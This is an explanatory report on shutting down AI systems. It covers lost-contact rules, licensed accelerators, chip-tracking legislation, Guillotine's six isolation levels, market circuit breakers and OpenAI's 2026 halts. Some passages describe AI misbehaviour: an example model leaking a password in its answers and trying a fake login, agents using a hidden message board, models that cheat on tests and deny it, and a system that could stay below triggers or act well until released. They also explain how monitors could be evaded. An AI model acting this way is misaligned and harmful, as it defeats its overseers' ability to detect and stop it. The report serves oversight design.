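Here p is the probability that the system is misbehaving, given that contact has been lost. H is the harm that stopping would prevent, so it excludes payments the bank has already made. C is the harm that stopping would cause, including any danger to people.

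To estimate p, an operator can compare how often each kind of silence occurs. Suppose that a link goes silent 20 times a year for ordinary reasons, and once in 50 years because the system is misbehaving and has cut it:

p = 0.02 ÷ (20 + 0.02) ≈ 0.001

The table applies this probability to two systems. All the numbers are invented, and putting a price on delayed treatment is crude.

| | Training run with internet access | Hospital model that sorts scans |
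|---|---|---|
| Probability of misbehaviour, p | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Harm that a stop would prevent, H | $50 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm, p × H | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of stopping, C | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Decision | Stop | Keep running |

The cost for the training run covers 2,500 lost accelerator-hours and one idle hour on 10,000 accelerators, at $2 per accelerator-hour. The run should stop whenever p is above C ÷ H, which is 1 in 2,000. The hospital model should stop only when p is above 1 in 50.

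The hospital's answer changes if the silence lasts. Suppose that only one ordinary silence in 100 lasts more than an hour, while every deliberate one does. After an hour, p is 0.02 ÷ (0.2 + 0.02), or about 9%. If the harm still to come is as large as before, the expected harm is now about $180,000, well above the cost of stopping. The hospital can therefore also use the rule to set a time limit. It should keep the model running through a short outage and switch it off after a long one.

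A more reliable link also makes silence more suspicious. With two ordinary silences a year instead of 20, p rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

### Cut cables and mass shutdowns

An attacker can cut contact deliberately, which the rule doesn't account for. If the hospital model stops whenever contact is lost, a criminal with access to the cable can shut it down and demand money to leave it alone. If the model keeps running, an intruder who has already taken control of it can cut the cable to escape supervision. The operator can't use past outages to estimate how often either will happen, because attackers will choose their targets partly by how the system responds. The operator can make the cable a less attractive target by adding a second link along a different route, and by making sure that a cut neither shuts the model down completely nor leaves it running unsupervised with all its powers.

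The rule can also go wrong when one outage cuts off contact with many systems, because the operator normally estimates C for a single stop. A hospital whose model has stopped can send some patients to a neighbouring hospital, unless the same outage has stopped the model there. Suppose the expected harm from leaving each hospital's model on is $50,000, and stopping one alone costs $40,000. Under the rule, each model should be stopped. But if all the models in a region stop together and the cost rises to $200,000 each, the rule implies they should stay on. Dependence on a single AI supplier makes such shared outages more likely.

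One stalled car in San Francisco would have been a nuisance, but dozens of them overloaded the hotline the city could have used to get them moved. Designers therefore have to work out in advance how much harm a default would cause across the whole fleet, as well as for one machine. A system that has lost contact may be unable to find out whether the others have lost it too.

The value of p also changes when many systems lose contact at once. If 500 systems lose contact in the same second, a broken network is a more likely explanation than 500 separate cases of misbehaviour. That is some reason to keep them running for a while, but a capable attacker might deliberately make the loss of contact look like a network failure.

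### Should every system stop?

Some designers make stopping the only response to lost contact. Guillotine shuts itself down when its heartbeat fails, and OpenAI's research models stop when Control Room becomes unavailable. The case for applying this rule to every AI system begins with its simplicity, because engineers can test it by unplugging a cable. The estimates of p and H, by contrast, are guesses made by operators who usually lose money when the system stops. If operators could claim exceptions for essential services, many would classify their own services as essential. Finally, where the possible harm is enormous, even a very small p justifies a stop.

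The argument for continuing a limited service when contact is lost is that a sudden stop would hurt some people. Stopping at once suits a training run, but it doesn't help a patient with a haemorrhage whose scan is waiting to be sorted. Frequent false trips of a dead-man switch also tempt staff to bypass it. A limited service could keep sorting scans while the harness blocked new tools, outside messages and changes to records, but these restrictions protect people only if something outside the model enforces them.

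A simpler backup removes much of this conflict, because the AI system can then stop while the service continues. The hospital could keep an older program that sorts scans by a few fixed rules, or train nurses to sort them using a checklist. If this cut the cost of stopping the model from $40,000 to $1,500, below the expected harm of $2,000, the model should stop even in a short outage. In a car, the backup could be a small separate controller, with its own power supply and sensors, that can only pull the car over to the side of the road. Cummings' proposal for San Francisco puts the backup on the overseers' side, so that fewer cars lose contact.

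The backup must not share the failed link, the power supply or the login service with the system it replaces. It also needs enough capacity, and staff need to practise using it regularly. Nurses who last sorted scans by hand five years ago will be slow and make mistakes, so stopping the model may do far more harm than estimated in the hospital's emergency plan.

Stopping is the better default, provided that it leaves the system in a safe state, unlike a vehicle that stops in the middle of a junction. An operator who wants an exception should have to show before deployment what harm a stop would cause, why no simpler backup would do, and how long the limited service may run without contact. The hospital in the example could justify an hour, but not leaving the model on indefinitely because nobody had answered.

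## Chips that need a renewed licence to run

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research job by refusing permission because OpenAI's own software is written to require that permission. Someone who stole the accelerators could install different software. Offline licensing builds the requirement into the accelerator itself. The chip needs a current licence signed by an outside authority, and it stops or slows down when the licence expires. The method is called "offline" because the licence can be delivered on a storage device, without a network connection.

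Offline licensing for AI accelerators is still only a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated off-switches of this kind as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

### From signature to stop

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version, which a manufacturer might be able to add to existing chips through a firmware update. A licence is a small file that contains the chip's identification number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key.

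1. When the chip starts up, it verifies its firmware and looks for a licence in its permanent memory.
2. It checks the signature, the chip number, and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

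Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At an assumed 1.5 GHz, that is about a week of running time:

10¹⁵ ÷ 1,500,000,000 ≈ 670,000 seconds, or 7.7 days

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, so an idle chip would use none of its budget. With either meter, the regulator can't name a date by which the chip must have stopped, as it could with an ordinary lease. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers fixed-term licences, but these would require the chip to have a clock that its owner can't set back.

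In another version, a chip with an expired licence slows down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a design, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, that cuts a GPU to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 10,000 such GPUs would have the computing power of 100 normal ones, so a three-month training run would take 25 years. But an agent that sends wrong payments could easily keep running on that much computing power, so this version is better suited to limiting training than to emergency stops.

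### Why refusing a licence can work when a command fails

A command to switch off has to reach the chip. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send one to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from signals and disconnected from the internet. Unlike a chip with Forzani's on-chip kill switch, a licensed chip stops if no message arrives, so the owner has to get a message through to keep it running.

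In this later design, each licence is valid only for a new random number from the chip, which prevents replay, as with heartbeats. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a cluster can't resume work by itself after a power cut, whereas automatic restarts can undo other kinds of stop. But an honest operator whose building loses power for a minute also needs thousands of new licences before work can continue.

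Operators who control the building where their chips are housed have faster ways to stop them, so licences are most useful for chips that overseers cannot reach directly. The drawback of licences is that a chip without a valid one stops doing legitimate work as well as harmful work.

### From smuggled chips to international agreements

The idea grew out of US export controls. Since 2022, the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rules by buying through third countries. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a hardened security module for high-end data-centre chips in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The module would stop a chip from running if it lacked current firmware or, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. Smuggled chips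 would become useless once their licences ran out.

The RAND paper, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, appeared the same month. Petrie's firmware design followed in April as a quicker but less secure alternative. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six.

That August, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The design adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure protects it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports for the British research agency ARIA, applies the design to international security. Governments could use it to verify claims about what a chip has computed and will compute. The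 design could also enforce licences, among other rules.

According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has yet published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic.

Petrie's 2025 design spreads the protection across the chip instead. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks each control a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and each needs its own licence. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

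The large number of blocks also creates more opportunities for false trips. Suppose that each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of failing and wrongly disabling its function:

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01

About one chip in 100 would then break down each year. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects chip designers to manage the risk as they do for other components. A design flaw would affect every copy of a block (a common-cause failure), so Petrie suggests using several different block designs in each chip.

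In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated a related idea, using the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a Wired article excerpted by CNAS (2024). Their scheme controls access to a model, whereas offline licensing would control the accelerator.

### Which parts already exist

Chips on sale already contain many of the necessary parts, but manufacturers built them for other purposes.

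| Part | What exists in shipped products | What is missing for licensed accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The H100 checks that its firmware is genuine and can reject old versions | Firmware that demands a licence |
| Keys | Each H100 has keys fused in at manufacture | A regulator's public key for checking licences |
| Counter | The H100 counts operations, data traffic and power use | A limit set by the licence, and protection against the owner |
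| Stop | Intel sells processors with features that a licence unlocks | An accelerator that stops or slows when its licence expires |
| Enclosure | Some security modules delete their keys if someone opens them | An enclosure that also lets an accelerator's heat out |

The counter needs protection because an owner who can freeze it can run the chip indefinitely on one licence. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for a licensing system, since they are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

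The chip also has to reject old firmware, or the owner could reinstall a version that doesn't require a licence. Even genuine firmware can have a flaw that attackers exploit on every chip that accepts that version. The manufacturer can also make mistakes. In 2021, NVIDIA limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

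The record of used licences needs similar protection. If it is stored in ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the memory before using a licence, then restore the copy and use the same licence again.

Physical attacks are harder to prevent because the owner can work on the chip undisturbed. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, distinguish enclosures that reveal tampering from those that respond to it, for example by deleting keys. Enclosures that reveal tampering are useful only if somebody inspects the chip. Those that respond to it can be set off by mistake, and even a low rate of false alarms would cause trouble in a cluster of thousands. A sealed enclosure also keeps out the technicians who repair the hardware.

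CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. Ansari adds another four years for the chips to become widespread enough.

### How long a licence should last

When the authority decides to refuse a renewal, the chip keeps running until its current licence expires. If chips renew at the moment of expiry and the decision comes at a random time, they keep running for half the licence period on average. With a 30-day licence, that is 15 days on average and 30 at most.

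Shorter licences stop chips sooner but make them more dependent on the licence server. In the table, the chips run continuously, their expiry times are spread evenly, and the server fails for four hours, about as long as the OpenAI outage in December 2024.

| Length of licence | Average running time after refusal | Longest running time | Renewals per chip per year | Chips stopped by a four-hour outage |
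|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 12 | 0.6% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 52 | 2.4% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 365 | 17% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 8,760 | 100% |

With 30-day licences, the outage would stop only about 56 of the 10,000 chips in a training run, but those 56 could hold up all the others.

Chips can avoid this by renewing early. If they renew when four hours remain, a four-hour outage won't stop any of them, but they will all have at least four hours left when the authority refuses. For a licence of length L that the chip renews when a reserve R remains:

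average running time after refusal = (L + R) ÷ 2

With a one-day licence and a four-hour reserve, a chip runs for an average of 14 hours after the authority decides to stop it. Shortening the licence can't bring the running time below the reserve, because the chip can't distinguish a refusal from a server failure. A signed refusal wouldn't help, because an owner who wanted to keep computing would withhold it from the chip. Any licensed chip that can survive a four-hour outage can therefore also run for four hours after a decision to stop it.

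Stockpiled licences extend this time. An owner with three unused 30-day licences could run a chip for another 105 days on average. Petrie proposes that regulators require signed proof from the chip that it has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

Existing chips may also have too little memory to record used licences if each licence is short. Petrie estimates that chips might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits, which are memory elements that can be written only once. If every licence uses one bit, 100 bits allow one licence every 18 days over five years, while hourly licences would need 43,800 bits. Chips that request each licence with a random number avoid this limit because they don't need to keep a record.

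Petrie recommends long licences, for example ones that last for days, so that there is time to restore contact by satellite or carry new licences to the site on storage devices. Such a licence would expire too late to stop an agent that is attacking another company, but its expiry could still stop a training run that is months from finishing.

### Back doors, stolen keys and foreign buyers

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post in August 2025 that NVIDIA's GPUs have no kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have any. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. His example was the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to decrypt messages and turned out to have security flaws.

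CNAS had argued the year before that licensing needs neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door. The manufacturer can tell buyers about the licence and publish the design. In Petrie's main 2025 design, the chip contains only a public key, so taking one chip apart reveals no secret that would unlock others. This is a good answer to the charge of a hidden back door, but the objection to a kill switch remains. An outsider can still disable the chip by refusing a licence, and an intruder who takes over the licence server could disable every customer's chips.

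The signing keys are an even more attractive target. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences and defeat the system. If every copy were destroyed, the chips would stop working permanently once their licences ran out. Backups protect against destruction, but each one is another copy to steal. In the 2025 design, the public key is built into the circuit, so it can't be replaced on existing chips after a theft. Petrie therefore suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

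Petrie also proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two thirds of an approved group. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys, but any four regulators could stop every chip by refusing to sign.

Foreign buyers have reason to worry about who holds this power. Days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in security mechanisms would preserve global trust in US technology. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one country disable their chips, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share that authority.

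Petrie argues in support of licensing that it might let manufacturers sell chips to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. These customers may prefer a chip that needs a licence to no chip at all, but only until another supplier offers a comparable chip that doesn't need one.

### Chips already sold

Manufacturers have already sold large numbers of chips without a licensing mechanism, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that each year of delay adds to their number. For years after licensing began, anyone who wanted to avoid it could use these older chips.

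Rapid growth in computing power would shrink the share held by old chips that need no licence. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence from a certain day, half of the total would be licensed after ten months and about 94% after 40, even if nobody scrapped an old chip. The old chips would still be able to train any model they could train on the first day.

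A firmware update could bring some of them into the system. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update, or that owners who refuse it could lose their warranty or easier approval of future purchases. An updated chip could then prove with a signed report that it runs the new firmware and will reject the old. These measures might persuade a large cloud company, but the threat of losing a warranty wouldn't deter smugglers, who don't have one.

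### The Chip Security Act

In the United States, Congress has focused on locating chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that required location checks and reports of diverted chips. For further safeguards, this version required only a study by the Commerce Department, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

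By November, the Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include it in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, so the Act was not yet law.

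According to Eastland, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Neither account mentions a requirement to disable chips or license their use.

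The industry had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but that week NVIDIA announced it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are.

The Act's original version did not prescribe a tracking method. One popular option, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known location. The chip signs its answer to prove its identity. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 km, because no signal travels faster than light:

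300,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2 = 750 km

Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold smuggled H100s, is about 2,500 km away. A smuggler can disconnect the chip so that it never responds. The authorities will then have grounds to investigate, but the chip will keep computing unless it also needs a renewed licence to run.

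## Graduated responses from restriction to full shutdown

An expired licence stops all work on an accelerator, and an emergency power-off stops a whole data hall. Most signs of trouble don't justify either. An agent that opens a file unrelated to its task may be confused, badly instructed or stealing data, and in the first few minutes nobody knows which. Isolation levels let the operator respond before the cause is known. They form a scale of restrictions from normal operation to destruction of the equipment.

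Some systems have to stop in stages. According to Perez, a sudden stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related argument that an off switch for AI is most useful as part of a wider plan for intervening.

### What each level has to specify

The operator has to decide in advance what triggers each level, who may order it, what it stops, what evidence it preserves, how to reverse it, and how long it may last. Otherwise, the engineer on duty will lose time working out what a level called "restricted mode" means.

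The trigger for a response should be something that people or software can observe, such as a number of requests per hour. A vague trigger such as "the model seems dangerous" leaves engineers to argue during the emergency about whether it has been met. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in which a company defines its triggers in advance, such as unusual patterns of use or outside reports of misuse, and then ranks incidents by potential impact and urgency.

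The need to preserve evidence affects the order of the steps, because anyone who wants to examine a running model has to do so, or copy its memory, before the power goes off.

Without a time limit, a mild level can become permanent. An agent may spend months under light restrictions because nobody wants to decide whether to clear it or shut it down. With a limit, the system moves to a stricter level when the time runs out, unless a named person renews the current one.

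Lawmakers have paid little attention to the later items on this list. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

### Guillotine's six levels

The most detailed published scale of responses has six levels and comes from Guillotine, a supervisory system that Mickens and colleagues have designed but nobody has built.

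**Standard** is normal operation. The model can receive any input and send any output, but every request to a device still goes through the supervisor cores, which can log it.

**Probation** restricts some inputs or outputs, adds logging, or both, according to commands from the control console. Users keep most of their service while the operator limits the damage and learns more.

**Severed** cuts the model off from every device, so it can no longer affect anything outside. GPUs count as devices, which leaves a large model with very little computing power unless the supervisor cores pass its calculations on. The model cores stay on, so engineers can read or change their memory, or give the model simulated replies and watch what it does.

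**Offline** powers down all the cores, including the supervisor's, and physically disconnects the network and power cables. The operator no longer has to trust the supervising software, but loses whatever was in memory. Reconnecting the cables reverses this level.

**Decapitation** damages the cables, so technicians have to replace them before the machine can run again. This makes it harder for someone to switch the machine back on by mistake, or because the model or an intruder has deceived them, but the machine is no more "off" than at the offline level.

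**Immolation** destroys the cores, cables, cooling and other equipment by fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or similar means. Any copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere survive.

Mickens and colleagues specify what each level stops and who may order it, but leave most triggers to an unspecified detector and set no time limits. The table fills these gaps with invented examples.

| Level | Example of a trigger | Evidence that survives | Example of a time limit |
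|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Routine logs | None |
| Probation | Four times the usual number of requests | Detailed logs | 24 hours |
| Severed | Data leaving by a hidden route | Logs and everything in memory | 3 days |
| Offline | A supervisor core fails a check | Files on disk | Until the investigation ends |
| Decapitation | Signs that somebody may reconnect the machine | Files on disk | Until technicians replace the cables |
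| Immolation | Every other level has failed and the building is empty | Only what is stored elsewhere | Permanent |

### An incident that moves through the levels

Suppose a company uses Guillotine to run a model that answers questions for 60 research laboratories. The model normally requests 200 database records an hour. At 9:00 one morning, the rate reaches 800.

At 9:02 the supervising software automatically puts the model on probation. The model can still answer questions, but it can read only the records related to them, and the software logs each request in full. At 9:20 an engineer finds fragments of a password hidden in the answers sent to one laboratory. Three administrators vote to sever the model, and by 9:24 all 60 laboratories have lost the service.

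The engineers copy the memory of the model cores, then offer the model a simulated connection and a fake account. The model tries to log in. At 11:10 a supervisor core reports an unexpected hardware error, and the system automatically goes offline, as designed. The live memory is lost, but the engineers still have the copy.

That afternoon, a technician receives a forged email in a manager's name, asking him to plug the network cable back in for a test. Three administrators order decapitation because they no longer trust that the cable will stay unplugged. They have no reason to burn the building down, since the machine is already off and its disks hold evidence.

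Two weeks later, the technicians replace the cables and five administrators vote to restart the model at the severed level. Further votes move it to probation with ten laboratories and then to standard. Mickens and colleagues don't require this gradual return, but it lets the company test its repairs before the model regains all its powers.

An immediate shutdown at 9:02 would have kept more of the password secret, but it would have erased the memory and left the engineers with nothing to test.

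### Three votes to tighten, five to relax

Guillotine's control console has seven administrators. Any three can move the system to a stricter level, but relaxing the level requires five. They vote through a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys. The supervising software can also tighten the level by itself but can never relax it.

This asymmetry exists because disconnecting a safe model loses the laboratories some hours of service, while releasing a dangerous one may cause permanent harm. Administrators will also find it easier to vote for a stop if they know the others can reverse a mistaken one.

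Suppose that each administrator has a 5% chance of being under an opponent's control, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are is:

1 − (0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ + 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.0038

The chance that at least five are is:

21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006

A wrongful tightening is therefore possible in about 0.38% of cases and a wrongful relaxation in about 0.0006%, a ratio of more than 600 to 1. Subverted administrators could also block a tightening by refusing to vote, but only if fewer than three honest administrators remained. An opponent would therefore have to control five, the same number needed to release a dangerous model.

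The rule also helps when administrators are asleep or on a plane. If each one is unreachable 30% of the time, the company can't reach the three it needs in about 3% of emergencies. It can't reach the five needed to lift the restriction in about 35% of cases, but that only keeps the model restricted for longer.

These arguments apply only to restrictions that can be reversed. Guillotine's rule requires the same three votes for immolation as for probation, so three subverted administrators could destroy a healthy data centre. A better rule would require five votes for the two destructive levels. Three opponents could then block destruction, while three honest administrators could still take the system offline.

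The calculation also assumes that each administrator is compromised by a separate attack. But all seven use the same console and depend on the same detector, so one forged report that the alarm was false could deceive them all. If there is a 1% chance of that, the chance of a wrongful relaxation is at least 1%, over 1,600 times the calculated figure. Adding administrators who read the same report would not reduce this risk. This is a common-cause failure, like those that affect duplicate safety channels.

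Having administrators check different sources of evidence offers better protection than requiring more votes. For example, one administrator could check the network equipment's traffic records while another telephones the laboratories. A mandatory one-day wait before loosening any restriction would also give them time to discover a forgery, but there should be no similar delay before tightening one.

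### Trading halts at 7, 13 and 20 percent

Stock exchanges have used graduated thresholds in real emergencies. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%. The next year, the exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a steep fall. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*, the breakers halted the market only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997.

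The current version measures the fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can begin at or after 3:25 pm, shortly before the market closes. A 20% fall ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

Trading halted at the first threshold four times in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread. The times and closing prices come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and their industry regulator with advice from large trading firms.

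| Date in March 2020 | Index reached −7% | Change at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 am | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 am | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 am | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 pm | −5.2% |

The study, in which the exchanges evaluated their own rules, concluded that the halts worked as intended and appear to have calmed the market. The index never reached the second threshold, but on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The closing prices don't settle whether the halts calmed the market, because nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them.

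On 16 March, the halt came one second after the market opened, when most of the shares in the index hadn't yet completed their opening auction, so the index was a poor measure of their current prices. The MWCB Working Group still recommended leaving the rule unchanged, but it wanted a separate organisation to calculate the index as a backup. Automatic shutdowns in a data centre also depend on the accuracy of the measurements that trigger them.

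China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, its regulator introduced a 15-minute trading halt at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. That day, it fell from 5% to 7% within minutes of reopening, and trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it began. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

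The Chinese regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which prices fall faster as they near a threshold. Traders sell early because they fear a halt will leave them stuck with their shares, and their selling brings the halt closer. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so traders who hadn't sold before the first halt had good reason to sell quickly once trading reopened.

Research on the effect is divided. The World Federation of Exchanges found in detailed trading data from March 2020 that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. It also quoted the New York Stock Exchange as saying that on three of the four days the market stabilised near the 7% level for most of the rest of the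 day.

A faster fall near the threshold doesn't prove that the threshold caused it, because bad news can speed up a fall too. "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", by Hui Chen and co-authors, separates the two with a theoretical model that compares the same market with and without a breaker. According to MIT Sloan, the paper finds that a breaker generally lowers prices merely by existing, though this result depends on the model's assumptions about traders. The earlier *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers in October 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. Three countries are too few to show whether the breakers made those losses worse.

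AI operators can copy several features of the US system. Its thresholds are far enough apart for one halt to have an effect before the next is triggered. Software imposes the halts without a meeting, and they end at a known time. Trading then resumes gradually. Since October 2020, index futures have restarted five minutes before shares, to help the market find a price. The companies that distribute price data test the halts four times a year, and each exchange has to take part in at least two of the tests. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a similar exercise for AI, the "stand-down drill", which checks that a whole team of agents has stopped working and lost its access.

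The comparison is weakest at the trigger, because no single index measures an agent's misconduct as a stock index measures a market's fall. An agent that knew its thresholds might also stay just below them, unlike a frightened trader. In the research laboratories example, it could request 790 records an hour indefinitely without reaching the trigger of 800. Exchanges publish their thresholds so that traders know what to expect, but an AI operator has good reason to hide some triggers from the model and to combine several measures.

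### Levels in use at OpenAI

AI companies have been readier to publish levels for how dangerous a model is than levels for how far to restrict or shut it down, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" capability. These levels describe how much harm a model could help to cause and determine which safeguards it needs, so a model can be at the Critical level even if it behaves perfectly. Perez found in October 2026 that no leading developer's framework provided for halting a model that was already running.

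OpenAI's practice has gone further than its framework. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*, the company told Congress in September that it was working towards monitoring that responds according to how serious the behaviour is. Its measures in 2026 already form a rough scale, though it introduced them one at a time.

The mildest response affects a single session. In July, OpenAI described a monitor that follows everything a model does in a long session and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is fast and causes little disruption, but the user can lift the restriction without anyone else's approval and usually wants the work finished.

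The next step up is Control Room, which stops one research job. Diario TI reports that the monitoring system can order the stop itself if the problem is severe enough. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's program may keep running without the model. In Guillotine's terms, this kind of stop is closer to "severed" than to "offline".

A more severe response is to pause many jobs at once. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused its leading models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume. After the September incident, it suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI disclosed in November that this pause lasted 11 days. The Insider reports that the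 models had no internet connection when training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since made training without live internet access the company's general approach.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to be able to throttle or suspend their models as well as shut them down, according to *OpenAI tightens controls* from the Office of Rep. Lieu.

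### The objection from delay

Escalating in steps takes time, which a fast or deceptive system can exploit. In the example, the model spent 22 minutes on probation while it was leaking a password. A more cautious system might behave well on probation until the administrators relaxed the restrictions. The operator also can't rely on the system's account of its own behaviour. Perez cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every leading model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it.

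Defenders of graduated levels usually reply that a response can skip levels. Guillotine, for example, goes straight to the offline level when a heartbeat goes missing. Defenders also argue that people hesitate to use a switch if its only setting is full shutdown, so removing the mild options could delay the first response.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the operator has to choose a response level for the next hour and wants to minimize the expected total loss.

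| Level | Cost of the restriction | Harm in the hour if the system is misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Probation | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Severed | $20,000 | $0 |

If the only choices are standard and severed, the operator should cut the system off once the probability of misbehaviour exceeds 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 2%. With probation available, the operator should impose it at 1,000 ÷ 900,000, or about 0.1%, but wait until 19% to sever the system, because probation already prevents most of the harm. Both sides are therefore partly right, since adding probation makes the first restriction come earlier and the full shutdown come later.

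Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much of the harm probation blocks, which here is 90%. If a capable system got around most of the restrictions and probation blocked only 20%, the operator should sever it at a probability of about 2.4%, almost as early as without the mild level. The danger is that the operator may not know probation is this weak. At a probability of 10%, an operator who wrongly trusted it would expect a total cost of $11,000, when the true figure would be $81,000 and severing the system would cost $20,000.

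Business Today reported that OpenAI's replay of the July 2026 activity gave more than 30 hours' warning. A five-step response with half an hour for each step would have taken only two and a half hours. Future agents may leave much less time. OpenAI concluded in its account of the incident that safeguards have to work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which rules out a vote of administrators as the first response.

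*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report, also gives evidence of hesitation. It reports that OpenAI staff had noticed agents communicating through a message board as early as late May, but decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell their superiors. The case is awkward for both sides, because the staff hesitated to stop the work but also didn't take the milder option of telling a manager. A fixed rule that puts agents on probation whenever they open an unplanned channel wouldn't have depended on the staff's judgement.

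In the September case, staff were already reviewing the alert but were unsure whether to stop the run. Blocking its access to the outside chatbot would have had little downside and given them time to debate whether to stop it. It is unclear whether they would have used this option.

Without finer controls, a company may also have to cut off more users than it was ordered to. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models, but the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so in June it withdrew the models for everyone.

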